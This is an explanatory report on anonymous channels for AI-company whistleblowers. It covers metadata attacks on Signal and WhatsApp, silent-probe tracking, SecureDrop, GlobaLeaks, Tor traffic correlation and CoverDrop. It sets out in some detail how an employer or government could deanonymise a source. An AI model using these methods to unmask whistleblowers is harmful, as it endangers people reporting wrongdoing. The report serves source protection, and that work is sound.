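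Delaying receipts by a random amount slows the attack because the attacker must use longer time windows. Martiny and colleagues tested this with 500,000 users who each sent 50 messages a day. Even with delays of up to an hour, which would make receipts nearly useless, the attack identified the sender after about 60 messages. Dummy messages also slowed the attack, but only in proportion to their number. With ten times the normal traffic, fewer than 1,000 possible senders remained after 100 messages.

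Letting people turn off receipts would help more, provided that when Dana turned them off, the official's phone also stopped sending them to Dana. Ordinary replies could still eventually link the two.

The researchers preferred to change where replies go. In their design, Dana's phone generates a new key pair for the conversation and uses it to open a mailbox with Signal without logging in. The phone then sends the official an ordinary sealed message containing the mailbox's address. The official's replies and receipts go to the mailbox, so the server sees traffic between the official and a mailbox with no known owner. Martiny and colleagues proved that the server can identify the official but not the person who started the conversation. They note that this fits whistleblowing, where the recipient can often be public.

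In a stronger version, the official opens a mailbox too. The server then has only one chance to identify the official, by detecting that a new mailbox appeared just after the official received a message.

One person could open millions of anonymous mailboxes, so the design gives each user a daily quota. It enforces the quota with blind signatures, which let a server sign something without seeing it. Dana's phone logs in and gets a signature on a disguised mailbox key. Later it removes the disguise and presents the signed key over a separate, anonymous connection. The server can verify the signature but cannot match it to Dana's login. The phone has to wait between the two steps, or their timing would reveal the match.

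Opening a new mailbox for every message would add less than a tenth of a second and less than a kilobyte of data. Martiny and colleagues estimated the server cost at under $40 a month for ten million mailboxes a day, excluding engineers' pay, but they worried most about the extra complexity. Signal would have to manage more keys and share them among a user's devices. Users would also need Tor or a similar tool to hide their network addresses, which would otherwise reveal who owned each mailbox. Even then, the server could detect when a conversation was active, which might suggest the sender's time zone.

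Signal acknowledged the findings before publication. As of 2025, its users still could not turn delivery receipts off altogether.

### Groups

A group chat produces an even more distinctive pattern. Suppose Dana shares a Signal group with a whistleblower lawyer and an adviser. When the lawyer writes to the group, the server relays the message to Dana and the adviser, and a moment later relays two receipts to the lawyer in quick succession. Brigham and Hopper call this burst a flurry in *Poster: No Safety in Numbers* (2023). An attacker watching the lawyer's account finds the flurries, counts who received messages just before each one, and subtracts the counts from a random window, as before. The accounts with the highest scores are probably the other members of the group.

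The bound for a group *G* is nearly the same, 1 − *m*|*G*|/*Cⁿ*, where |*G*| is the number of members and *C* is the smallest of their individual values of *c*. Dana's group requires fewer than five pairs of windows beyond the 74 needed for one correspondent. An attacker could therefore learn who is in the group even if the service kept no readable list of members.

There is less evidence for group conversations than for two-person ones. Brigham and Hopper confirmed the pattern of receipts on emulated phones, but they published only the theory, and their simulations were still under way. Their analysis also assumes that every member is online and that the person under observation belongs to only one group. A whistleblower lawyer is likely to be in dozens, a case Brigham and Hopper leave to future work.

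### Probing a phone with silent messages

The attacks described so far require a view of the whole service's traffic. *Careless Whisper* (Gegenhuber, Günther and colleagues, 2024, presented at the RAID security conference in 2025) describes one that requires only a phone number. The attacker sends messages to the phone and measures how long each receipt takes to come back.

Ordinary messages would alert the phone's owner. But on WhatsApp and Signal, a phone also returned a receipt, without displaying anything, when someone reacted with an emoji to a message that did not exist. The sender did not have to be a contact. Using a new prepaid SIM card and modified software, Gegenhuber and colleagues could send these probes to a WhatsApp user twenty times a second. Signal started queuing probes when the researchers kept sending several a second, so they limited themselves to one a second. Threema,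 a Swiss messenger, did not return receipts for reactions, and they found no silent way to probe it.

The delays depended on what the phone was doing. On an iPhone with WhatsApp, receipts took about two seconds when the screen was off, about one second when it was on, and roughly a third of a second when WhatsApp was open. Signal and other phones showed similar patterns, though Android models had to be calibrated individually. Each linked computer also sent its own receipts, so an attacker could tell when someone's office desktop came online.

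In a test outside the laboratory, the researchers probed a co-author's devices every two seconds during an evening trip to work. The home computer stopped responding at 19:28. The phone's delays changed as it moved from Wi-Fi to the mobile network, changed again during a call, and returned to a Wi-Fi pattern at 19:45. A work laptop then came online, and the order of its receipts identified it as a Mac. The co-author explained the events afterwards, so the test does not show that a stranger could have interpreted them all correctly.

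None of this reveals whom the target is writing to. But the paper gives as an example of a likely attacker a "nosy employer" who might want to know whether staff use their private phones at work. It does not report that any employer has done this.

Receipts are hard to remove because they signal to the sender's phone that the other phone has decrypted the message and the key can be deleted. Gegenhuber and colleagues therefore suggested keeping receipts but not sending them to strangers, ignoring reactions to messages that don't exist, and adding a few seconds of random delay. The delay would make measurements of screen activity less precise, but would do almost nothing against the attack on sealed sender, which still worked with delays of an hour.

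### What Signal and WhatsApp have changed

Gegenhuber and colleagues reported the problem to Signal and to Meta, which owns WhatsApp, in September 2024. By November, WhatsApp appeared to have fixed one of the leaks, which showed whether someone had its web version open in Firefox. Otherwise, Meta said twice in the following year that it had passed the report to its engineers, and Signal did not answer.

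In December 2025 a developer published a working tool based on the research. According to heise's *WhatsApp and Signal*, the tool's makers said that both services were still vulnerable. WhatsApp had a setting to block messages from unknown accounts, but it took effect only above a certain number of messages, which the company would not disclose. CyberInsider's *Tool allows stealthy tracking of Signal and WhatsApp users through delivery receipts* also found that neither service had fixed the underlying flaw.

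Meta has since made some fixes. SecurityWeek's *Researcher Spotlights WhatsApp Metadata Leak as Meta Begins Rolling Out Fixes* describes a change that makes it harder to identify a WhatsApp user's operating system, though a researcher could still tell Android from iPhone. WhatsApp also said it had fixed a related problem in how it handled invalid messages. Silent probes are invalid messages, so this may have partly fixed the vulnerability they exploit, but the company gave no details.

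It is harder to establish whether Signal has fixed the problem. Heise quoted its developers as advising users to stop people from finding their account by phone number and to give out a username instead. In the Privacy Guides Community forum thread *Apps REFUSE TO PATCH "Design Flaw" that tracks EVERYTHING you do* (2026), one user, who had asked in March for a switch to turn off receipts for individual contacts, knew of no fix by Signal. Another participant could not get receipts from strangers on Signal at all and wondered whether the app had changed. Nobody in the thread confirmed whether it had.

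By July 2026, Signal's help pages described how users can withhold receipts from anyone whose message request they have not accepted. To do this, the user turns off the "allow from anyone" option for sealed sender. If this works as described, it should stop strangers from probing a phone, but not a manager or colleague who is already a contact.

Regulators and safety groups also face an awkward choice, because an official who turns the option off to avoid being probed gives up sealed first messages from insiders. For a published tip line, hiding the insider's first message probably matters more than hiding when the official's phone is in use, especially if the line has its own phone. Dana, who doesn't expect messages from strangers, can leave the option off.

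### Who could use these attacks against an insider

The attack on sealed sender and its extension to groups both require a log of deliveries across the whole service. Signal's answers to subpoenas indicate that it keeps no such log, but the company could start one, by choice or under a government order, and so could a hacker who controlled its servers. The log would cover only messages sent after it began, and Dana's report might be finished by then. On WhatsApp, an investigator would not need a statistical attack, because the service already records who messages whom.

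An AI developer can normally see only Dana's end of the exchange, through its office Wi-Fi. It could try a crude version of the attack on two employees messaging each other from the same office, because it would see data leave one phone and reach the other moments later. That might expose colleagues planning a joint report, although other people's Signal traffic would make the match uncertain.

The developer could more easily probe Dana's phone, since it probably has the number on file. But it would have to choose its suspects beforehand and be probing their phones when the message was sent. Suppose it later learned, perhaps from papers in a lawsuit, that the official had received a tip at 22:15, and its measurements showed that Dana was using Signal then. That single match would be weak evidence, because many people use Signal at that time.

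Attacks that use a delivery log become more effective as two people exchange more messages. One report sent as a single message produces one target window, which leaves Dana among about a thousand candidates in a service with a million users. If the official asks questions and Dana answers them over several evenings, the exchange could easily pass the five messages that sufficed in the simplest simulation, or even the thirty or so needed in the worst case. Sending the same text as one long message instead of ten short ones produces one window instead of up to ten, but the message's size stands out more. Read receipts and typing notifications also add traffic between the two people. Signal lets users turn off read receipts, and Martiny and colleagues found that users could disable typing notifications too.

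Exchanging only one message loses most of its protection when the list of suspects is short. Suppose a government has a delivery log from the messaging service and the names of the thirty employees who opened the test report. If each of the 29 employees other than Dana has a 0.1% chance of receiving a message in the second after the official does, the expected number who do is about 0.03. If Dana received one in that second, that single message is probably enough to identify Dana.

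## Tor and anonymous drop boxes

A delivery log can link Dana to an official because both have accounts with the same messaging service. A drop box removes the need for a shared service and for Dana's account. It is a website, usually on the recipient's own server, where people leave messages and files. Visitors normally reach it through Tor, which passes their traffic through a chain of volunteer-run relays. The best-known drop box software is SecureDrop, maintained by the Freedom of the Press Foundation, a US nonprofit. Dozens of news organisations use it, including ProPublica and *The New York Times*.

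Suppose the regulator does nothing about the failed containment test, and Dana decides to send a written account of it to a newspaper. Dana uses a personal laptop on a café's Wi-Fi.

### From the café to the newspaper

Dana opens Tor Browser, a modified version of Firefox. The browser picks three relays from a public list and sets up a separate encryption key with each. It keeps the same first relay, called the guard, for weeks or months. It cuts outgoing data into cells of equal size and encrypts each cell three times. Each relay removes one layer of encryption and passes the cell on, so the guard has access to Dana's network address but not to the data's final destination. The Intercept's *SecureDrop Tor Hidden Service Now Uses HTTPS* (2015) traces Tor's original name, The Onion Router, to these layers.

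If Dana were visiting an ordinary website, the third relay would connect to it directly. A SecureDrop site is an onion service, a server that people can reach only through Tor. Its address consists of 56 letters and digits followed by ".onion". Tor computes the address from the server's public key, so an impostor without the matching private key cannot answer at that address, though one could still trick Dana into typing a different one. The connection takes four steps:

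1. The newspaper's server keeps Tor connections open to a few relays, called introduction points, and publishes a signed list of them in a directory.
2. Dana's browser fetches the list through Tor and checks the signature against the onion address.
3. The browser chooses a relay as a meeting point, connects to it through two others, and sends the meeting point's name to the server by way of an introduction point.
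4. The server builds its own path of three relays to the meeting point. The browser and the server then agree on a key that none of the relays has.

Dana's message therefore usually crosses six relays, and no single one of them handles both Dana's network address and the newspaper's.

| Observer | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Café Wi-Fi | Dana's laptop exchanging data with a Tor relay, the times and the amounts | Which site Dana is visiting |
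| Guard | The café's network address, the next relay, times and amounts | The site or the message |
| Middle relay | The guard and the meeting point | Dana's address, the site or the message |
| Meeting point | The nearest relay on each side | Dana's address, the site or the message |
| Newspaper's internet provider | The newspaper's server exchanging data with Tor, times and amounts | Dana's address or the message |
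| SecureDrop server | The message, any files and Dana's codename | Dana's address |
| Journalist | The message, any files and the time of the latest one | Dana's address or codename |

The codename replaces a username and password. On the first visit, the site shows Dana seven random words, which Dana must enter again to read replies. The words come from a list of about seven thousand, according to *Designing the next generation of SecureDrop* (Myers, 2025), a talk by one of the project's engineers. That allows 7,000⁷ codenames, or about 8 × 10²⁶, roughly the number of possible 15-character passwords made of letters and digits. Journalists see a second, unrelated codename, so a reporter who talks carelessly about a source cannot give away Dana's login.

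Dana then types a message or uploads a file. SecureDrop's *How To Submit* gives a limit of 500 megabytes. The server encrypts the submission with the newspaper's public key before writing it to disk.

### What the newspaper can be made to hand over

A SecureDrop server does not record visitors' network addresses, browsers or operating systems. It keeps the date and time of each source's newest message and overwrites them when the source writes again, so a week of questions and answers leaves only one timestamp. Anyone with a court order for this data has to serve it on the newspaper, which can contest it. The SecureDrop project contrasts this with a leak investigation in which the US government obtained records for twenty Associated Press phone lines without the AP's knowledge.

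The server is a weak point in the design. According to SecureDrop's *Threat Model*, it handles every message in readable form before encrypting it and may keep that text in memory for up to 24 hours. It also handles the codename whenever Dana logs in. Someone who took control of the server could therefore read new submissions as they arrived, though not the older ones on the disk. The document dates from an early version of the software, but the server still does the encrypting.

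The newspaper has to protect itself from Dana too, since anyone can upload a file that contains malware. For years, journalists downloaded submissions on one computer, copied them to a USB stick and opened them on another that never connected to the internet and held the only decryption key. According to Myers, this also prevents a booby-trapped PDF from signalling that someone has opened it. That helps insiders, because a document taken from an employer could contain such a signal without their knowledge.

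Newsrooms now use the SecureDrop Workstation, a single laptop divided into isolated virtual machines. One holds the decryption key, others open files and are then deleted, and none of these has network access. This is much less work than carrying USB sticks around, but the separation now depends on software. In November 2026 SecureDrop patched a high-severity flaw in the Workstation. Attackers could exploit it only if they could already run code on the machine, and the developers knew of no attacks that had used it.

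### Traces that Tor does not cover

According to SecureDrop's documentation, a forensic examiner could find that someone had used Tor Browser on a source's computer, though ordinarily not which sites they had visited. Myers describes a visit to SecureDrop as leaving no trace on the computer, but the documentation is more reliable on this point. Tails, an operating system that runs from a USB stick and retains nothing after shutdown, leaves fewer traces.

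Dana also has to find the newspaper's onion address, which is usually on an ordinary web page about sending tips. The Guardian suggests that people whose browsing may be recorded should not go straight from its information page to its SecureDrop site. They could write down the address and connect later or from a different computer. Otherwise, a network log might show a visit to the newspaper followed a minute later by a connection to Tor.

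In September 2026, SecureDrop added *Warning sources against using AI chatbots*, which advises newsrooms to tell sources that their prompts and search histories may be used against them. The advice covers any service linked to a person's identity, whether used for research or for preparing material. It matters especially for AI insiders, because their employer may run the chatbot. An engineer who asked that chatbot how to contact a journalist, or to edit a draft of the report, would be sending the request to the employer's own systems.

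### The redesign

SecureDrop is not end-to-end encrypted, because the server can read messages when they arrive. Adding Signal's protocol would fix this, and one of Myers's predecessors built a prototype, but both devices would have to store the protocol's changing keys. Tor Browser erases its data when Dana closes it, and Dana is supposed to be able to log back in with only seven words.

Dana's browser could encrypt those stored keys with the codename and leave them on the server. On a service with millions of users, nobody would learn much from one more encrypted file. Myers points out that a drop box might have only one or two users a day, so a new file would suggest a new leak to anyone who had broken into the server.

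The server could also let every visitor download all the waiting messages and try to decrypt them, with each message readable only by its intended recipient. The server then needs no accounts. But anyone on the internet could count the messages, and an intelligence agency could save copies every day and read them once it had a quantum computer able to break the encryption.

In the new SecureDrop Protocol, the server sends encrypted clues before it sends any messages. Suppose it always sends 500 clues. If three messages are waiting for various people, three clues are real and 497 are dummies, and if forty are waiting, 460 are dummies. Dana's browser tries to decrypt all 500, and any clue it can decrypt contains what it needs to fetch a message for Dana. A stranger can't decrypt any of them or tell how many are real. The server also regenerates the clues for each request, so a stranger can't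 compare today's with yesterday's.

*The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) sets out the full design and analyses its security mathematically. The design adds protection against quantum computers and makes messages deniable, meaning they contain no cryptographic proof of who wrote them. In the paper's benchmarks, it runs fast enough in a browser.

End-to-end encryption would make it safer for a newsroom to rent a cloud server. The present design requires two physical servers on the organisation's premises and someone competent to maintain them. The hardware costs $2,200 to $2,400. A small AI safety group might find it easier to pay for the hardware than to maintain it, so the redesign could matter more to such groups than to a large newspaper.

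It also creates a new problem, because the encryption has to happen in Dana's browser, and a browser normally takes its code from the website it is visiting. A hacker who controlled the server could send altered code that copied the message before encrypting it. SecureDrop's developers are therefore also working on WEBCAT, which lets a browser verify a site's code. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *SecureDrop looking back at 2025* (2025) placed both projects "further out on the horizon". Berra and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that integration would begin that year, but in August SecureDrop's documentation still described a server that encrypts submissions as they arrive. An insider using a drop box at the end of 2026 should assume that its server can read the message.

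### GlobaLeaks

SecureDrop suits newsrooms, which want tips from strangers and have room for its servers. Public bodies, companies and campaign groups more often use GlobaLeaks, free software that began in Italy with the Hermes Center, a digital rights group. Its administrators can write a questionnaire and send different kinds of report to different staff. The person reporting gets a 16-digit receipt, which works much like SecureDrop's codename.

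The main difference for an insider is that an organisation can offer GlobaLeaks as an onion service, an ordinary website or both. On the ordinary website, as with any web form, the local network can usually identify the site and the server receives Dana's network address. The form may look the same either way, and a promise of anonymity on the page may not show how the connection was made, so an insider would have to check.

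### When few people use Tor

A network operator can recognise most Tor connections by comparing their destinations with the public list of relays. SecureDrop's *Before you submit* says that people who monitor a network may be able to detect Tor use from logs, even long afterwards. The statement on SecureDrop's website that visitors who launch Tor Browser are "now anonymous online" is too simple.

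A criminal case at Harvard University shows that a network's records of Tor use can help identify an anonymous sender. On the morning of 16 December 2013, someone emailed bomb threats naming four campus buildings, and the university evacuated them during final exams. According to an FBI agent's affidavit, the sender had used Tor to reach Guerrilla Mail, which provides temporary email addresses. Harvard's records showed that one student had used Tor on the campus wireless network in the hours before the emails arrived. FBI agents interviewed the student that evening, and the student confessed to sending the threats to avoid an exam.

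The investigators knew that the sender had used Tor that morning, and the university could identify who on its network had done so because its wireless system linked devices to people. Nobody broke Tor's encryption or traced the emails through its relays. People often describe the student as one of a handful of Tor users on a large campus. That is probably right, though the affidavit names only the one student and gives no count of the others. The network records alone would have been weak evidence if several hundred people had used Tor that morning, but the student's confession established who sent the emails.

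The bomb threat was a serious crime, and finding the sender quickly was in everyone's interest. A lawful safety report can expose its sender in the same way, because a network log records that a device contacted Tor, whatever the reason. An AI developer's office network can link devices to employees at least as well as a university's can.

Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees, and four of them, including Dana, used Tor on the office network in the week before a newspaper called with questions about the containment test. Thirty people, also including Dana, had opened the test report. If Tor use had nothing to do with who opened the report, the expected number of other people on both lists would be 29 × 3/2,000, or about 0.04, so Dana would very likely be the only person on both. If 400 employees used Tor every week, about six others would be on both lists, and the comparison would be very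 weak evidence that Dana contacted the newspaper.

The calculation can also mislead the employer. The thirty people who opened the report might include security researchers who use Tor for their work. If Dana had used Tor only at the café, one of them could be the only person on both lists. A newspaper does not normally disclose how a tip arrived, so the employer might not know that Tor was involved.

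A developer has good reason to investigate Tor connections from its offices even when no news story has appeared, because someone stealing model weights could use Tor to send them out. An insider who uses Tor there may therefore attract attention that an ordinary visit to a news site would not. SecureDrop and BBC News' *A guide to using SecureDrop* both tell sources never to use an employer's network or hardware. They also warn against using a home network, where the internet provider could log the Tor connection.

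### Guessing the site from its traffic

Tor hides the name of a site, but loading a page still produces a pattern of traffic. In website fingerprinting, an observer visits many sites through Tor, records the pattern for each, and trains a program to recognise them. The observer then runs the program on someone else's connection. The observer needs access only to Dana's end of the connection, so the operator of an office network could try it.

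Website fingerprinting works very well in laboratories. Sirinam, Imani and colleagues (*Deep Fingerprinting*, 2018) recorded about a thousand visits to each of 95 popular sites and trained a neural network to tell the sites apart. The network identified the right site more than 98% of the time. But it only had to choose among sites it had been trained on, and automated browsers loaded one home page at a time. Real people open several tabs, follow links, and use different versions of the browser.

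Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022), in *Online Website Fingerprinting*, tested the method on real Tor traffic. They ran an exit relay, the last relay before an ordinary website, where they could see the destination and use it as the correct answer for training. Accuracy exceeded 95% when monitoring five popular sites, but fell below 80% with as few as 25. Their result is the better guide to how the attack would perform outside a laboratory, but it does not apply directly to drop boxes because visits to onion services never pass through an exit relay.

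How an onion site is built may affect how easily it can be recognised. In *How Unique is Your .onion?*, Overdorf, Juarez and colleagues (2017) compared 482 onion sites and found that the attacks identified some far more reliably than others, so an average success rate is a poor guide to any particular site. According to SecureDrop's documentation, it is very difficult for someone monitoring a local network to deduce that a person is using the software, but that judgement is older than all three studies. Because SecureDrop sites run the same software and have similar pages, an observer might find it easier to tell that Dana was using SecureDrop than to identify which newspaper's site it was.

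Even an accurate fingerprinting program can produce mostly false alarms. A program might detect 95% of visits to SecureDrop and wrongly flag 1% of visits to other sites. If a network carries 2,000 Tor page visits in a month and one is to SecureDrop, the program will flag about 20 visits to other sites, and an alarm will have only about a 5% chance of being right. If the network carries only 20 Tor visits and one is to SecureDrop, the expected number of false alarms drops to 0.19, and the chance that an alarm is right rises to 83%. Fingerprinting is therefore most informative where Tor is rare, but on such a network the employer may learn nearly as much from the list of Tor users.

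A large upload makes it easier to guess that someone is using a drop box. Most web users download much more than they upload, so a laptop that spends ten minutes sending data into Tor stands out, even if no program can identify the site. A short written account is too small to stand out in this way.

### Matching the two ends

Tor passes data on quickly because web browsing would be unusable if every click took minutes. A burst of data that leaves Dana's laptop therefore reaches the newspaper soon afterwards, with much the same size and timing. Someone who can observe both ends can match the bursts without decrypting anything. Tor's designers acknowledged this limitation in their 2004 paper on the network, and Tor still has it.

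The clearest public example is a German investigation that journalists revealed in September 2024. The German broadcaster DW reported that federal police had used timing analysis in 2021 to trace an operator of Boystown, a platform for sharing child sexual abuse material. The Tor Project, which maintains the software, published its own reconstruction in *Is Tor still safe to use?* (isabela and pavel, 2024). It believed the target had used an old version of Ricochet, a messaging app that turns each user's computer into an onion service.

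That helped the police because anyone who knew the address could contact the target's computer and make it build new paths through Tor. If the police ran enough relays, one of them would eventually be next to the target's guard, and they could tell when this happened from the timing of traffic they had sent. They then had to find out who was using that guard. *Law enforcement undermines Tor*, a timeline on the website of Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club (a German hackers' association), describes how the phone company Telefónica reported customers who connected to a relay named by the police. This took a few days. According to isabela and pavel, the guard had few users, and the police could compare connection times with the periods when the target was online.

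The Tor Project replied that the network was healthy and that people could still browse with it anonymously. It noted that newer versions of Tor and of Ricochet's successor restrict which relays can sit next to a guard, which makes the first step much harder. It also said it had flagged thousands of bad relays since the attacks of 2019 to 2021. The Tor Project has an obvious interest in reassuring its users, and it had not seen the case documents. But Marx, who had seen them, told DW that there was "no evidence" of a risk to people who only use Tor Browser. The timeline lists the current type of onion address among those affected, and the Tor Project could not confirm whether the service in question had the newer protection.

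Dana is harder to trace than the Boystown operator was. Tor Browser does not accept connections from strangers, so nobody can make Dana's laptop build new paths. Dana is also online for perhaps twenty minutes, whereas the police in Germany had months of a target's activity to compare.

The newspaper's end is easier to watch. Its server runs all day, usually in the newspaper's own building, so an observer with legal powers knows which internet line to monitor. The server gets only one or two visitors a day, so there are few bursts of traffic to sort through. Suppose 40 megabytes arrive on that line from Tor between 22:15 and 22:24. An investigator who could also obtain traffic records from carriers would look for a customer who sent about that much to a Tor relay in the same nine minutes. In the café example, this would lead to the café's Wi-Fi connection, and the investigator would still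 have to find out who had been there. SecureDrop does not disguise the timing, whereas the *CoverDrop White Paper* describes a system meant to hide the contact itself.

An AI developer investigating a newspaper story would ordinarily see only the office end of a Tor connection. It could see both ends if Dana reported through an internal hotline that the company hosted itself, for example on GlobaLeaks. The office network logs might show Dana's laptop sending data to Tor at 14:10, and the hotline's server might record a new report at 14:11. The company could compare the two records without help from a carrier or a court.

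## How cover traffic hides that a message was sent

In the hotline example, the company could match its two records because Dana's laptop sent data to Tor at 14:10 and would otherwise have sent none. Cover traffic removes that difference by having many people's devices send dummy messages that look exactly like real ones, whether or not anyone has something to report. An observer can still record that Dana's phone sent a message, but cannot tell whether it was a dummy.

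The main system in use is CoverDrop, which Cambridge computer scientists designed and *The Guardian* built into its news app. The newspaper launched it in 2025 as Secure Messaging.

### Why it runs inside a news app

The design of *CoverDrop* (Ahmed-Rengers, Vasile and colleagues, 2022) grew out of a survey and two workshops. The researchers checked the websites of 24 news organisations and found that only twelve offered sources any encrypted channel. Three of those linked to it from the home page. In September 2019 the researchers met 20 journalists and security specialists from British news organisations, then presented an early design to about 40 staff at one of them.

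The journalists explained that sources tend to make first contact through a convenient channel and move to a safer one later, when the first contact may already have exposed them. The move can also show an observer that the conversation has become important. SecureDrop was safer, but a message took about a day to get through because staff had to carry it between computers by hand, and some sources gave up waiting.

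A news app avoids some of this. Many people already have one, so having it on a phone reveals little, and every other reader's phone can send dummy messages. The Guardian later interviewed five of its journalists, who said that sources seldom stay anonymous to the reporter, because the reporter has to check who they are. CoverDrop therefore focuses on hiding the contact between source and reporter from everyone else.

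### From Dana's phone to the journalist

Suppose Dana has had the Guardian's app on a personal phone for years. *CoverDrop White Paper* describes the deployed system, in which a message travels as follows:

1. The first time any reader opens the app, it creates an encrypted file, called the vault, and a queue of eight dummy messages.
2. Dana opens Secure Messaging, memorises a passphrase of three random words and types a message. The app compresses the text and pads it to 512 bytes, which usually leaves room for a little over 800 characters.
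3. The app encrypts the message for the chosen journalist, then encrypts it again for the CoverNode, a server on the Guardian's own premises. The result is about 800 bytes long and replaces the first dummy in the queue.
4. When Dana leaves the app, it waits for a random time, typically ten minutes on average, and sends the first two messages in the queue. It then adds two new dummies at the back. Every other reader's app does the same after each use.
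5. The CoverNode removes the outer layer of encryption, discards the dummies and holds the real messages until enough traffic has arrived. It then shuffles the real messages, adds dummies of its own to bring the total to 500, and publishes the batch, which the designers call a dead drop.
6. Each participating journalist's computer downloads the whole batch and tries to decrypt every message in it. Only the chosen journalist's computer can open Dana's.

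The random wait in step 4 hides the time Dana spent typing. Without it, an observer might notice a long gap between the last article Dana downloaded and the messages that followed. If the average wait is ten minutes, half the waits are shorter than seven minutes and about one in twenty lasts more than half an hour, so a long gap could just be a random wait.

The CoverNode is a mix, a type of system that the cryptographer David Chaum proposed for email in 1981. A mix alone would stop an observer from matching Dana's message to one in the published batch, but the observer would still know that Dana had sent a message. The readers' dummy messages hide that too. The CoverNode also adds a new layer of encryption to each message before publishing it. Otherwise, an attacker could send test messages, recognise them in the published batch, and rule them out.

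Replies travel the same way in reverse. The journalist's computer sends a mixture of real replies and dummies to the CoverNode, which publishes them in much smaller batches. Every reader's app downloads every batch, so a download doesn't reveal who expects a reply. Dana's app tries to decrypt the batches once Dana enters the passphrase.

In *Guardian source messaging tech bringing in 'much higher quality' of tips* (Tobitt, 2026), Guardian staff describe a delay of up to an hour in the exchange. A reply may take longer to appear on Dana's phone, because under the published design the app fetches new batches at most once every 24 hours.

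### The vault

The vault protects Dana if someone later examines the phone. Every reader's phone has a vault of the same size, and the app updates the file's modification date each time it starts. If Dana has never used Secure Messaging, the vault is empty and encrypted with a random passphrase that nobody knows. According to a launch statement from the University of Cambridge, the feature's home screen gives everyone the same choice between getting started and checking an existing vault.

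The queue needs similar protection, since a real message may be waiting in it when someone takes the phone. Each of its eight entries has a random-looking tag. A secret key inside the vault lets the app recognise the tags of real messages, but without the passphrase all eight look like dummies.

The app uses a three-word passphrase on iPhones and about half of Android phones, where each guess requires a secret that cannot leave the phone's security chip and takes about a second. The words come from a list of 7,776, which gives 7,776³, or about 470 billion, combinations. A fast computer could try that many quickly without the chip's limit, but at one guess per second it would need more than 14,000 years. Other Android phones lack the chip, so the app gives their owners five words.

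The vault does not fully protect against someone who copies it twice, because if its contents have changed between the two copies, the owner has probably used it. The designers assume that Dana would notice the first inspection and reset the phone. The new SecureDrop protocol by Berra and colleagues avoids this problem by storing nothing on the source's device between visits.

### What changed before launch

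The researchers had tested their 2022 design only as a prototype. Building it into a real app forced several changes:

| Feature | 2022 design | Deployed design |
|---|---|---|
| Sending | One message at a fixed interval, such as every hour | Two messages after each use of the app |
| Messages waiting on the phone | A seized phone could show that one was waiting | Eight entries that look alike |
| Mix | Runs inside a protected area of the processor | Runs on a locked-down server, with the protected area planned for later |
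| When the mix publishes | After a fixed number of messages | After a maximum number, or after a set time if a minimum has arrived |
| Journalists' message keys | Long-lived | New every day, each valid for two weeks |
| Wrong passphrase | Could erase the vault | Shows a warning that does not imply the vault was ever used |

Hourly sending failed because Apple and Google restrict what apps can do in the background, especially apps that people rarely open. The new schedule also saves data, because a phone whose owner has stopped reading the Guardian sends nothing.

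It has a drawback that the older schedule would have avoided. Suppose a million people open the app twice a day, at times spread evenly over 24 hours. Only about 83,000 phones would send anything in a given hour. If an observer watching all the phones learned the hour in which one of Dana's messages reached the CoverNode, the anonymity set would shrink from a million to about 83,000. If the observer learned three such hours, only about 580 phones would have been active in all of them. More phones than that would remain in practice, because real readers have habits, such as opening the app at breakfast.

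The published batches do not reveal those hours, because each contains 500 messages however many are real. The observer would need to get them from the journalist's records or from Dana. If the observer has a list of suspects, one of those hours might be enough to identify Dana. Suppose ten of the thirty employees who opened the test report use the app daily, including Dana. On average, fewer than one of the other nine would have sent anything in that hour.

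### Strong anonymity, low delay, little data

Any system of this kind has to trade delay against dummy traffic. *Anonymity Trilemma* (Das, Meiser and colleagues, 2018) showed that, against an observer who can watch the entire network, an anonymous communication system can have at most two of three properties: strong anonymity, low delay and low bandwidth use. Strong anonymity here means that the observer's chance of success is negligible. Tor keeps delay and bandwidth use low, which is why an observer at both ends can match the traffic entering the network with the traffic leaving it.

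A counting argument shows where the limit comes from. Let *N* people use a service, and let one of them send a real message in each round. Everyone also sends a dummy in each round with probability *b*, and the service delivers every message within *d* rounds. When a real message comes out, its sender must have been active in the last *d* rounds. The number of people who were active is at most about

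*d*(1 + *bN*).

When the service relies mainly on dummies, the delay *d* multiplied by the dummy rate *b* must be close to 1 for the set of possible senders to include all *N* users. Halving the delay therefore means doubling the dummies. With no dummies, *b* is zero and the delay has to last *N* rounds, long enough for everyone to have sent a real message.

The table below applies this to a service with a million users, 50 real messages an hour and messages of 800 bytes:

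| Longest delay | Each phone sends | Possible senders | Upload per phone per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Real messages only | About 50 | Almost nothing |
| 1 hour | One message an hour | 1,000,000 | 19 kilobytes |
| 1 minute | One message a minute | 1,000,000 | 1.2 megabytes |
| 1 second | One message a second | 1,000,000 | 69 megabytes |
| 2.3 years | Real messages only | Up to 1,000,000 | Almost nothing |

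Few newspapers would ask readers to upload 69 megabytes a day to protect sources, but 19 kilobytes is much less than a photograph. CoverDrop accepts the delay. *Comprehensive Anonymity Trilemma*, a later paper by Das, Meiser and colleagues (2020), found that users who actively coordinate can do better than the first result predicted, but they can't avoid the trade-off.

Replies account for most of CoverDrop's data use. *CoverDrop White Paper* gives example settings in which the CoverNode publishes a batch of 20 replies, each 600 bytes, about once an hour. Each phone would then download 288 kilobytes a day and upload only 3.2 kilobytes, assuming two uses of the app. A million phones would download 288 gigabytes a day and upload 3.2 gigabytes. The newspaper can handle this traffic because the content delivery network that distributes its articles can also distribute copies of the batches.

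### How many people provide cover

The designers illustrate these settings with a hypothetical app that has 30 million installations and up to 5 million daily users. The app would send the CoverNode up to 850,000 messages an hour, of which 50 to 100 would be real. The CoverNode would publish a batch whenever 500,000 messages had arrived, or after an hour if it had at least 100,000.

The Guardian's app is smaller. Tobitt reports that the newspaper put the app's daily users at one million in September 2025. If each user's app sent four messages a day, an average of about 167,000 would arrive each hour, enough for hourly batches under the example settings. Fewer than 100,000 might arrive in the quietest hours of the night, and the batch would then have to wait. The Guardian may have chosen different thresholds for its app.

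The number of people who use the app daily matters more for cover than the number who have installed it. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues note that an observer of the whole network can tell which phones have used the app recently, so the other phones provide no cover. They cite figures suggesting that a news app may have only a hundredth as many daily users as installations.

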